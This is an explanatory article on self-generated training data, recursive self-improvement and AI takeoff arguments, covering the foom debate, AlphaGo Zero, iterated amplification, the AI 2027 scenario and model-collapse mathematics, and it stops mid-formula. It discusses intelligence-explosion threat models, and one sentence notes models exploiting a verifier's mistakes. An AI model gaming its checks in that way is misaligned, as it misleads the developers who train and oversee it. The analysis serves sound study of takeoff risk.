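# Self-generated training data and recursive self-improvement in arguments about AI takeoff

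## What self-generated data, recursive self-improvement and takeoff mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Later writers used "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. They still disagree about whether takeoff would last decades, years or days.

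A newer argument concerns training data. Language models have learned mostly from material that people wrote, recorded, graded or built, which is slow to produce. Some researchers expect AI progress to speed up sharply once models can make their own training examples and improve the process that improves them. The parts of this argument are separable, because a model can train on its own outputs without recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement need not make progress fast.

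### The data a language model learns from

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the first and largest stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict text that people wrote for other purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training sets with an immense number of examples from across the internet, which developers and data workers first collect, clean and filter. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions unreliably.

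Developers then add data made for the purpose. OpenAI used the two classic kinds to train InstructGPT, a model it published in 2022. People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Its scores guided the rest of the training. Ranking answers is easier than writing them, since people can often tell which of two essays is better without being able to write either.

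The newest kind is the RL environment, a simulated task with a built-in reward, used for reinforcement learning (trial and error). Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, give the example of a spreadsheet clone. The model receives an instruction such as "build a pivot table of revenue by region", clicks and types to produce a result, and an automatic grader compares that result with a reference solution. Training then uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights. Firms employ specialists to build the tasks, most of which cost between $200 and $2,000 each.

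RL environments usually combine human and machine data. The model learns from its own attempts, which are self-generated data, meaning examples produced by the model in training or its direct predecessor. The task and the grader usually come from people, so they count as human-derived data.

### Generating, selecting and training

The basic loop is easiest to see in a small invented case. A model is shaky at arithmetic, and its developer has 1,000 sums.

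1. The model attempts each sum four times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A calculator checks the 4,000 attempts and keeps those with the right answer.
3. The developer trains the model on the kept attempts, working included.
4. The retrained model attempts the sums again, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model starts out getting 500 easy sums right 90% of the time, 300 medium sums right half the time and 200 hard sums right never. If it tries each sum four times and a calculator checks the answers, about 2,400 correct attempts are kept, 1,800 at easy sums and 600 at medium ones. The chance of getting a medium sum right at least once in four tries is 15 in 16, so the new training set contains a correct solution to about 281 of the 300. Training makes those solutions more probable, and the model gets medium sums right more often in the next round. The hard sums add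 nothing to the training set because the model got none of them right. It may solve some of them later if practice on the other sums carries over, as when a model that has learned to reliably carry digits gets its first long addition right.

The calculator is essential because it removes the wrong answers, so the training target differs from what the model would have produced anyway. Without it, the model would train on all 4,000 attempts and have only its own habits to copy. The best possible imitation of a model's outputs is the model itself, which is why *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes pure self-imitation as "an identity operation". In practice the copy is imperfect, and repeated copying can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety over generations.

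A verifier is anything that checks a model's answers, such as a calculator, a proof checker, a test suite, the rules of a game or another model. A model can also judge its own answers, but this helps only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Verifiers also miss some errors, as when a calculator that checks only the final number accepts a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

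Reinforcement learning runs the same loop with a different last step. Common algorithms compare several attempts at one task and make the better-scoring ones more probable. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. As the model improves, it will learn less and less from the 1,000 sums, and somebody or something has to supply harder ones. In self-play the model does this itself, producing its own opponents or problems as well as its own answers.

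### How much people still supply

If the worked solutions had come from a stronger model, the procedure would be distillation. The distinction matters for any argument about takeoff because a small model that improves by learning from a large one may only be acquiring abilities that already exist, and the best model in the world has no better model to learn from. The terms used in the literature often obscure this difference. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires a self-improving loop to run without continuing human annotation but allows it to include teacher models, so a system can meet the definition while learning from a more capable model.

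"Without human data" also needs care, because a training method can remove people from one part of the loop and still depend on them in another. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on questions that people supplied and keeps the reasoning that leads to the recorded answer. In Absolute Zero, a later method, the model invents its own programming puzzles, and a program that runs code checks both the puzzles and the solutions. Absolute Zero still starts from a base model pretrained on an enormous quantity of human text. This is standard in what Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call the "zero-data" regime, where "zero" refers only to data added after pretraining. AlphaGo Zero went further by learning the board game Go from random weights, although people had written the rules of the game.

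| Method | Starting weights | Problems | What selects the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Trained on human text | Mostly requests from people | Human rankings, through a reward model |
| STaR | Trained on human text | Questions from people | Answers that people recorded |
| Absolute Zero | Trained on human text | The model's own puzzles | A program that runs code |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random | Positions from its own games | The rules of Go |

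People can closely supervise a loop even if it uses no new human data. A person may review every change to the system, an automatic signal may drive the changes while people audit the results and decide what to release, or the system may validate and apply its own changes without review. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all fall under the second arrangement.

### Improvement once, repeatedly and recursively

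One pass through the sums improves the model once. Ten passes may improve it ten times. Neither fact shows that the model is getting better at improving. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the point in a formula, here slightly simplified:

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

X(k) is the thing being improved at version k, Φ(k) is the feedback, and I(k) is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. In the arithmetic case, X is the model, Φ is the results of checking answers with the calculator, and I is the routine of sampling, filtering and retraining. The improvement is repeated if the improver stays the same from round to round, and recursive if the changes also make the improver better.

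Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, set out what evidence would show recursive self-improvement. A fixed improver can produce a better final system, with gains that accumulate over rounds and recur when someone reruns the loop from the start, so these results don't show that the improver has improved. Showing that requires what they call a swap test, which applies the earlier and later improvers to the same starting system with the same budget and compares the results. Showing that improvement compounds requires repeating the test and finding that the advantage grows.

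The arithmetic loop is hard to classify because the model writes the solutions and so forms part of its own improver. A swap test could settle whether that matters. It would train one fresh copy of the original model on 2,400 correct solutions from the first round and another on 2,400 from the fifth, then compare their arithmetic. If the second copy is better, then getting better at arithmetic has also made the model better at producing training data, and the loop is recursive in a modest sense. It would still stall once the model could learn nothing more from the 1,000 sums. Chen, Wang and Qu accordingly separate bounded self-refinement, which works towards a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system also changes the standard or the machinery of improvement.

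Recursive self-improvement has more than one definition. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who used it for self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." A fully autonomous system could meet Anthropic's definition but not Yudkowsky's if each successor improved on the last by less. A laboratory where people still did part of the work could get compounding gains from its AI tools for years, which would meet only Yudkowsky's definition.

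### The data loop and the research loop

Much confusion about self-improvement comes from conflating two feedback loops. In the data loop, a model makes training data for its successor, as in the arithmetic case. In the research loop, AI does the work of AI researchers by proposing experiments, writing the code, interpreting the results and devising better training methods. For example, a model might discover a way to train networks with half the computation, and it may do so without writing any training examples.

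The research loop is the wider of the two. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts collecting data as one part of AI research and development, alongside new algorithms, training procedures and better hardware. It also describes a case where the two loops overlap because AI did a researcher's job and produced training material. An employee of a leading AI company used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

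Evidence about one loop is often weak evidence about the other. Model collapse can occur when models learn from their own outputs, so it gives no direct reason to doubt that an AI could write training code that runs faster. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. This is evidence about the research loop and doesn't show how well Claude could teach a successor from its own outputs. The data loop is also limited by the supply of sound verifiers and fresh problems of the right difficulty, while the research loop is limited by computing power for experiments and good judgement about which experiments to run.

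### Fast takeoff, slow takeoff and the software intelligence explosion

A "fast" takeoff has meant very different lengths of time. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Forecasters now usually call a takeoff fast if it takes a year or less, which Bostrom would mostly have called moderate. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, reports the chances of getting from the first AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff to superintelligence in under one year and in under three.

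The researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would require average growth of about 19% a year over those four years. At 3% a year, roughly the recent world rate, output takes about 23 years to double.

The economic test can also give a different result from a test of capabilities, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI-driven output starts out tiny and quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. For a long time AI barely affects the total. The first one-year doubling begins when AI accounts for about a third of output, and in the four years before that, the whole economy grows by only about two thirds. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI output grew at a constant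 rate throughout.

A software intelligence explosion is one route to a fast takeoff, in which AI progress accelerates because AI keeps improving algorithms and data while the stock of computing hardware grows little. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, include synthetic data in "software", so the data loop is part of this route. They expect software to come first because its delays are short. They estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months and that adjustments after pretraining take much less, whereas building new chip factories takes years.

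Acceleration here means that each advance of a given size, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, arrives sooner than the one before. That requires each doubling of research input to yield more than a doubling of output. Otherwise automation speeds up progress, perhaps by a lot, but the pace then slows. Some of the experts at the Georgetown workshop expected such a slowdown. Others thought that the tasks AI could not do would limit overall progress, however quickly it did the rest, or that progress would keep creating new kinds of work for human researchers.

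Even if an intelligence explosion happens inside AI companies, its effects might reach the rest of the world late. The delay depends largely on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. An AI with high sample efficiency could move from AI research to medicine or manufacturing after seeing a few examples, unless it also had to wait for a long series of real-world experiments. An AI with low sample efficiency would first need people, or machines acting in the physical world, to collect a lot of new data.

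## Why independence from human data is treated as a threshold

Dependence on human data can limit how capable AI becomes, if a model that imitates people never gets much better than they are. It can also limit how fast AI improves, if each advance has to wait for people to write, record or grade something. Writers who treat independence from human data as a threshold are usually concerned with speed, but their favourite evidence, a program that learned Go without human games, is mainly relevant to the limit on capability.

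### From Good's machine to the foom debate

The original argument for an intelligence explosion did not treat data as a constraint. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that outdoes people at every intellectual activity, and thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from it. But an explosion requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, and Good offered little support for this beyond a guess that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

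He thought an instructor would teach the machine much as one teaches a child, with positive and negative reinforcement, and that it would need ordinary language for the teaching to go fast. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), people educate the machine, teach it how it works, and then ask it to design a larger and more economical one. People supply the education up to that point, and the machine carries on from there. An editor's note at the end of the essay raises an objection still in use, that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields because they get clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language".

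Human knowledge became a point of dispute in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that it would rise far above everything else within weeks or hours. He attributed this to architecture, the algorithms with which a mind learns and reasons. He pointed out that chimpanzee brains are built much like ours, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. In his view, an AI able to rewrite its own algorithms would be working on the part of a mind that matters most.

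Hanson thought that content mattered more than architecture. He cited the experience of Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s built Eurisko, a self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge hand-coded store of common knowledge. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson reduced the disagreement to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights about architecture are. He thought they were small, because most of the value of innovation comes from many minor improvements by many people. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson put the odds that a single hand-coded AI will suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, while Yudkowsky put them at over 10%.

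If Hanson was right, accumulated human knowledge slows AI takeoff, because a new AI has to acquire it, mostly from people, before it can compete with them in every area.

Yudkowsky also supplied the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, which makes a threshold plausible. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to 0.9994 more, the reaction dies away, but at 1.0006 it grows, so a tiny change in a smooth process produces a different kind of behaviour. The analogy fits data quite well, because a pile below the critical point still multiplies neutrons that arrive from outside. At 0.9, each outside neutron leads to ten in all, and at 0.99 to a hundred, but the outside supply still sets the level of activity. Above 1, the reaction no longer depends on that supply. Human data would be the outside supply, and models would reach the threshold when they make enough good data to sustain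 their own improvement.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that came close to demonstrating independence from human data. Its predecessor, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero skipped that stage and started with only the rules.

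The system combined a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of who would win, v. The search simulated 1,600 lines of play before each move. At each step, a simulation followed the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average value of the positions already reached through that move, and a bonus that was larger for moves the network rated highly and shrank with each visit.

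Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 5%. The search starts by trying A most of the time. If the positions after A turn out badly, A's average value falls, and more simulations go to B. By the end, B might have received 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, or 75%. The program will then usually play B, and training will push the network's 5% for B towards 75%.

Each finished game supplied training examples made up of a position, the search's visit shares π, and the eventual result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

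l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The logarithmic term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the term in c penalises large weights to guard against overfitting. The improved network then guided the search in the next batch of games, so the search also got stronger and produced better targets for training the network.

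All the improvement comes from the gap between how well the network plays on its own and how well it plays with search. That gap was still large when training ended. The final network scored 3,055 Elo on its own and 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The rules of Go provided a reliable training signal, since they determine a winner even if both sides play terribly.

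AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. It overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 hours beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, 89 games to 11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that imitating experts caps ability, and Silver and Hassabis (2017) reasonably concluded in *AlphaGo Zero* that the self-taught program's method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

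The evidence about pace is less friendly to the threshold. DeepMind's ratings allow a rough check:

| Program | Known for | Human games in training | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beating Master 89–11, October 2017 | No | 5,185 |

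AlphaGo Master used essentially the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human games and some hand-made features. Of the 1,446 Elo points that separate AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Zero, 1,119 had already been gained with Master. Go programs were therefore improving very quickly while they still used human data, and dropping that data accounts for at most the remaining 327 points.

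Computing power also replaced the human games. At 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take about 12 years to play one after another. To finish them in three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once.

### Yudkowsky's reading and Hanson's reply

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the result as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Players had built up Go knowledge over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better. He argued that, on Hanson's account, such stores of knowledge should have prevented rapid gains. The program was also simple and came from a single laboratory, whereas Hanson expected progress to need components from many firms. The speed struck Yudkowsky most. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human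 reach, without redesigning themselves. Something that looked like foom could therefore happen without recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system in which self-play is possible. A defender of Hanson could reply that the wider world contains many facts that no amount of thinking will reveal and that people have taken centuries to collect. Yudkowsky answered that people absorb such knowledge from one another fairly quickly, so the defender would need to explain why an AI couldn't.

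Hanson replied that he had never denied that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's. He doubted that one system could outpace everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He argued that computer science has long had simple general tools with superhuman performance at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. In his view, useful software mostly consists of complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He therefore considered the discovery of another tool weak evidence about whether a few of them will ever be enough for such a broad range of tasks.

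Hanson's argument is stronger on breadth, since nothing about Go shows that a simple method can learn medicine or law. But his reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower point that where a system can generate its own experience and check it, centuries of human knowledge may be no protection. Language models have since fit neither man's view neatly. They depend on a vast stock of human content, as Hanson's view would suggest, yet a simple and general learner acquires it from raw text without anything like Lenat's hand-coding. They also made AI far more dependent on human data than AlphaGo Zero had been, which raised the question of whether a language model could, like AlphaGo Zero, learn from experience it generated itself.

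### Thinking longer, then training on the result

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Christiano described a general version of AlphaGo Zero's training method in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). He treats the search as one example of "amplification", meaning any procedure that calls a model many times to get a better answer than a single call would give. Distillation then trains the model to produce the better answer in a single call, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Because the model learns from answers it produced itself when given more time, the process doesn't require a more capable model.

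Outside Go, amplification could mean breaking a question into pieces or writing out a longer chain of reasoning. For example, to decide whether a long contract allows subletting, a model could answer a separate question about each relevant clause and combine the answers. Training would then teach the model to reach the same conclusion in one step, so it could use its thinking time for harder questions.

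This helps only if the longer procedure is more accurate than the model's immediate answers. Suppose the contract question splits into five parts, the model gets each part right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the combined answer is right about 77% of the time. A model whose immediate answers are right 60% of the time can usefully learn from these combined answers, but the same training will make a model worse if its immediate answers are right 85% of the time.

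Christiano notes that AlphaGo Zero converges towards a fixed point, a way of playing that further search no longer changes. A model in an IDA loop could likewise settle on answers that further thought doesn't change, and these could be wrong. The rules of Go determine who won, but questions about contracts have no comparable check unless someone provides one.

Christiano proposed IDA as a way to make AI systems more capable without giving them a reward function that fails to capture what people care about. He hoped that letting a well-intentioned system think longer would preserve its intentions. Forecasters writing about takeoff have treated IDA more simply, as a method for making AI more capable.

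### Self-generated data in two forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented self-generated data as a possible way past the "data wall" in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He worried that AI companies would reach this wall once they had used most of the good text on the internet. He compared ordinary pretraining to skimming a textbook. A student learns far more from the same pages by stopping to think, trying the exercises and finding out where they went wrong, and he expected the laboratories to find some equivalent for models.

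His example was the original AlphaGo, which first imitated human games and then improved by playing itself. He argued that language models had done the first part, and that finding a counterpart to the second would get them past the data wall and eventually past human ability. His intelligence explosion begins only after that, with automated researchers fitting about a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expects researchers to have solved the data problem by then, and the obstacles he discusses are mainly limited computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and ideas that get harder to find.

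*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes more of the steps. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through several generations of models.

1. In January 2027 OpenBrain trains Agent-2 with help from Agent-1. It generates and filters a great deal of synthetic data, but also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Agent-2 never finishes training: each day's version learns from data that the previous day's version produced.
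2. By March, copies of Agent-2 fill three data centres and do nothing but make training data. OpenBrain gets IDA to work well beyond games, so that models learn to do quickly what earlier ones could do only with great effort. The result is Agent-3, a superhuman programmer.
3. With coding automated, OpenBrain can turn out training environments quickly, and it uses them to teach Agent-3 what it is still bad at, such as judging which research is worth doing and coordinating large teams.
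4. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that the optimists expect this kind of automated research to produce a learning algorithm about as efficient as a human's, which can learn new fields from mostly synthetic data, with a little human or real-world data as a check.

*AI 2027* describes no single day on which the models stop depending on people. At the start of the year OpenBrain is buying more human data than ever, and the models contribute a growing amount alongside it. The more important change comes at step 3, when AI begins to make the environments used to teach AI research. This connects the data loop to the research loop, and most of the later acceleration depends on that connection.

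### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Put together from its parts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Human-derived data sets the pace of AI progress.
2. Models can make training data that is better than the data they learned from.
3. This data goes on improving as the models do.
4. All this holds across many skills, including those of AI research.
5. Once human data no longer sets the pace, no other input does.

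If all five are true, AI progress should speed up sharply once models can do without human data.

People tend to pass over premise 1 because AI progress so obviously depends on human data, but progress can depend on that data without being limited by it. Cars depend on tyres, yet a free supply of tyres would hardly change how many cars the world makes. If a shortage of chips or experiments is what mainly limits progress, then a model that makes its own data saves its developer some money and speeds progress up a little. The AlphaGo ratings look rather like this case.

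AlphaGo Zero establishes premise 2 for one game. Its search produced better moves than its network, and the network learned from them. Premise 3 requires more, since an IDA loop can improve for many rounds and then stop at its fixed point. Self-play in Go delayed this because the opponent was always exactly as strong as the player, so the problems got harder as the player improved. A language model practising on a fixed set of sums doesn't get harder problems as it improves.

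AlphaZero is the best early evidence for premise 4. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind applied a generic version of the algorithm to chess, shogi and Go, without adding knowledge of the games beyond their rules. The method was impressively general, but all three games have exact rules and a definite result, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each. AI research falls somewhere between a board game and ordinary life, because a computer can run code and time it, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. Tom Reed and Tom Davidson, two researchers on AI's economic and social effects, disagree about how much of this knowledge has to come from experience in the world.

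The argument depends mainly on premise 5 to get from faster progress to an explosion, yet that premise has the least historical support. When DeepMind stopped using human games, it needed a great many machine games, which took computing power to generate. Someone who accepts the other four premises can therefore expect a burst of progress that lasts until the next shortage. Growth models are one way to estimate how soon that shortage would come.

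A fast takeoff is also possible even if the argument fails. If premise 1 is false because progress depends mainly on new algorithms, AI systems that do research could still speed up progress enormously by finding them. Good's version of the argument had no premise about data.

### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano expects AI to transform the world quickly by any historical standard, but he doesn't think this requires a threshold or that one is likely to appear. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will have built one that is mediocre at it, which will already have accelerated progress. He argued similarly that by the time people can be removed from a process altogether, they will be contributing only a little, so removing them won't cause a sudden acceleration.

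Applied to data, the argument starts with a training set that takes 1,000 hours of expert work to prepare. Models take over half of that work, then half of what remains, and so on, until after ten steps experts are needed for only about an hour. Eliminating that last hour makes the developer independent of human data, but it saves far less expert time than the earlier steps, which saved 999 hours. If expert time had been the only constraint on progress, each halving would have doubled the pace, and people would have noticed the acceleration long before the last step. More probably, something else, such as computing power, would have become the main constraint along the way.

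Yudkowsky's chain reaction analogy is compatible with gradual progress. A nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.99 is still below the critical point, but it already multiplies the neutrons supplied from outside by a hundred. If AI development is similar, models should get more and more out of a given amount of human data before they can do without it. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a single insight making the factor jump, say from 0.5 to above 1. The disagreement therefore comes back to Hanson's old question of how much individual insights contribute.

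Yudkowsky's historical example of a jump is the human mind. Evolution made our ancestors' brains only modestly different from those of other apes, yet the result was a species that builds cities. Christiano answers that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so it could miss large, easy gains in that ability until they happened to become useful. AI companies are spending heavily on the abilities they want, so they should find such gains along the way. Go may have been more like evolution in this respect, since few people had put serious money into Go programs before DeepMind did. If so, the two-year leap in Go is a poor guide to progress in fields where thousands of well-funded researchers compete.

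The continuous view is weakest in assuming that half-working versions are useful. A verifier that is right most of the time can be worthless for training if the model learns to exploit its mistakes. Progress on a skill might then be slow for years and become rapid once somebody builds a sound verifier. Overall progress would still be fairly smooth if these jumps came at different times, with programming early and surgery late. AI research is the worrying exception, because an AI that suddenly became good at it might build the missing verifiers for everything else.

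## Mathematical results on training with a model's own outputs

Most of the mathematics on self-training is about how much outside correction it takes to prevent model collapse, and how much correction can then improve a model. The results concern very simple systems, such as bell curves and straight-line fits, because people can solve those exactly. They bear on two premises of the argument about data: that models can make better data than they learned from, and that this data keeps improving.

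### A bell curve that learns from itself

The simplest "model" is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² (a measure of its spread). Each round of training draws N numbers from the current distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, takes the sample's average, x̄, as the new mean and the average squared distance from x̄ as the new variance. The new variance comes out slightly too small, because x̄ sits closer to the sample than μ does:

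Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + N(x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages Nσ². The last term averages σ², since the mean of N draws has variance σ²/N. The middle term therefore averages (N − 1)σ², and dividing by N gives an expected new variance of (1 − 1/N)σ². After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/N)^t times the original. With N = 100, the expected variance falls by half after 69 generations and by over 99% after 500.

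Correcting the bias doesn't stop the variance from collapsing. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N keeps the expected variance constant, but only because a few runs with enormous variance balance the many in which it has nearly vanished. A number that rises or falls by half each round with equal odds behaves similarly. Its expected value never changes, but a rise and a fall together leave it at 75% of where it started. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in the repeated Gaussian fit goes to zero with probability one.

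Meanwhile, the mean drifts randomly with each generation. Under maximum likelihood, the variances of these random steps sum to exactly the original σ² over all generations. The distribution therefore collapses to a single point, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

Something similar happens with words. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* measures the diversity of a list of outcomes by the chance that two random draws differ, and shows that resampling N outcomes removes an average of 1/N of that diversity per generation. Rare outcomes disappear first. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000, and once its frequency is zero it never returns. A real language model is less prone to this loss because it generalises and can produce phrases absent from its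 training data.

The loss is also very slow when N is large. With a million samples per generation, a thousand generations remove about 0.1% of the variance. If the sample size grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of generations, the total loss stays limited however long the process runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds this threshold for the Gaussian case and shows that errors in the same direction every generation require much faster growth, roughly with the square of the number of generations. Sampling noise alone is thus a weak reason to expect large models to collapse, and persistent errors are a greater danger.

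### Keeping the original data

The bell curve forgets because each generation throws away the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out what happens if the data piles up instead. Their model predicts a number from d inputs by a weighted sum, which it learns from T examples with noise of variance σ². It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from the result. After n rounds the expected error is:

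- replacing the data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- accumulating the data: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and about 1.63 times under accumulation.

The reason is dilution. Round i's data makes up 1/i of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The larger dataset accounts for only part of the benefit. If each round instead replaces everything with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated data would have been, the squared error added in round i shrinks only as 1/i. The total error then reaches about 5 times the original after 100 rounds and keeps growing slowly.

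Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but every later model is still worse than the first, which learned from real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the same drawback. Keeping the old data limits the harm of training on a model's own outputs, but it gives developers no reason to train this way.

### Mixing in data that is consistently wrong

In practice a developer might train once on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed this for a similar linear model. A fraction p of the examples carries labels from a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far that rule departs from the true one. With n examples in total, and n much larger than d, the error is approximately

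σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term and leaves the second untouched. With d = 100 and both σ² and c² equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

Dohmatob and colleagues warn that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. This is true as they define collapse, but the resulting error floor is only c²/10,000, so a developer would need a great deal of real data to notice it. Giving the synthetic examples less weight removes the floor only if their weight falls to zero.

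The apparent contradiction with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is partly a difference in definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserve "collapse" for error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues also use it for error that levels off instead of continuing to fall.

The floor also depends on the order of training. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studies models that learn from one example at a time. Shuffling real and synthetic examples together preserves the floor, but training on all the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards removes it. This is because the synthetic data then only sets the starting point, and its errors fade as the model trains on real examples. If the synthetic rule is close to the truth, this starting point can reduce the amount of human data the model needs, though it still needs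 some at the end to correct the remaining errors.

### Zenil's proof and its assumption

An earlier version of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by the computer scientist Hector Zenil and colleagues, went beyond such special cases. It offered a proof that self-training degenerates if the outside signal fades to zero over successive rounds. The current version corrects this.

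Let P be the true distribution, Q(t) the model's distribution at round t, and α(t) the share of the next round's target that comes from outside:

Q(t+1) = α(t)P + (1 − α(t))Q(t)

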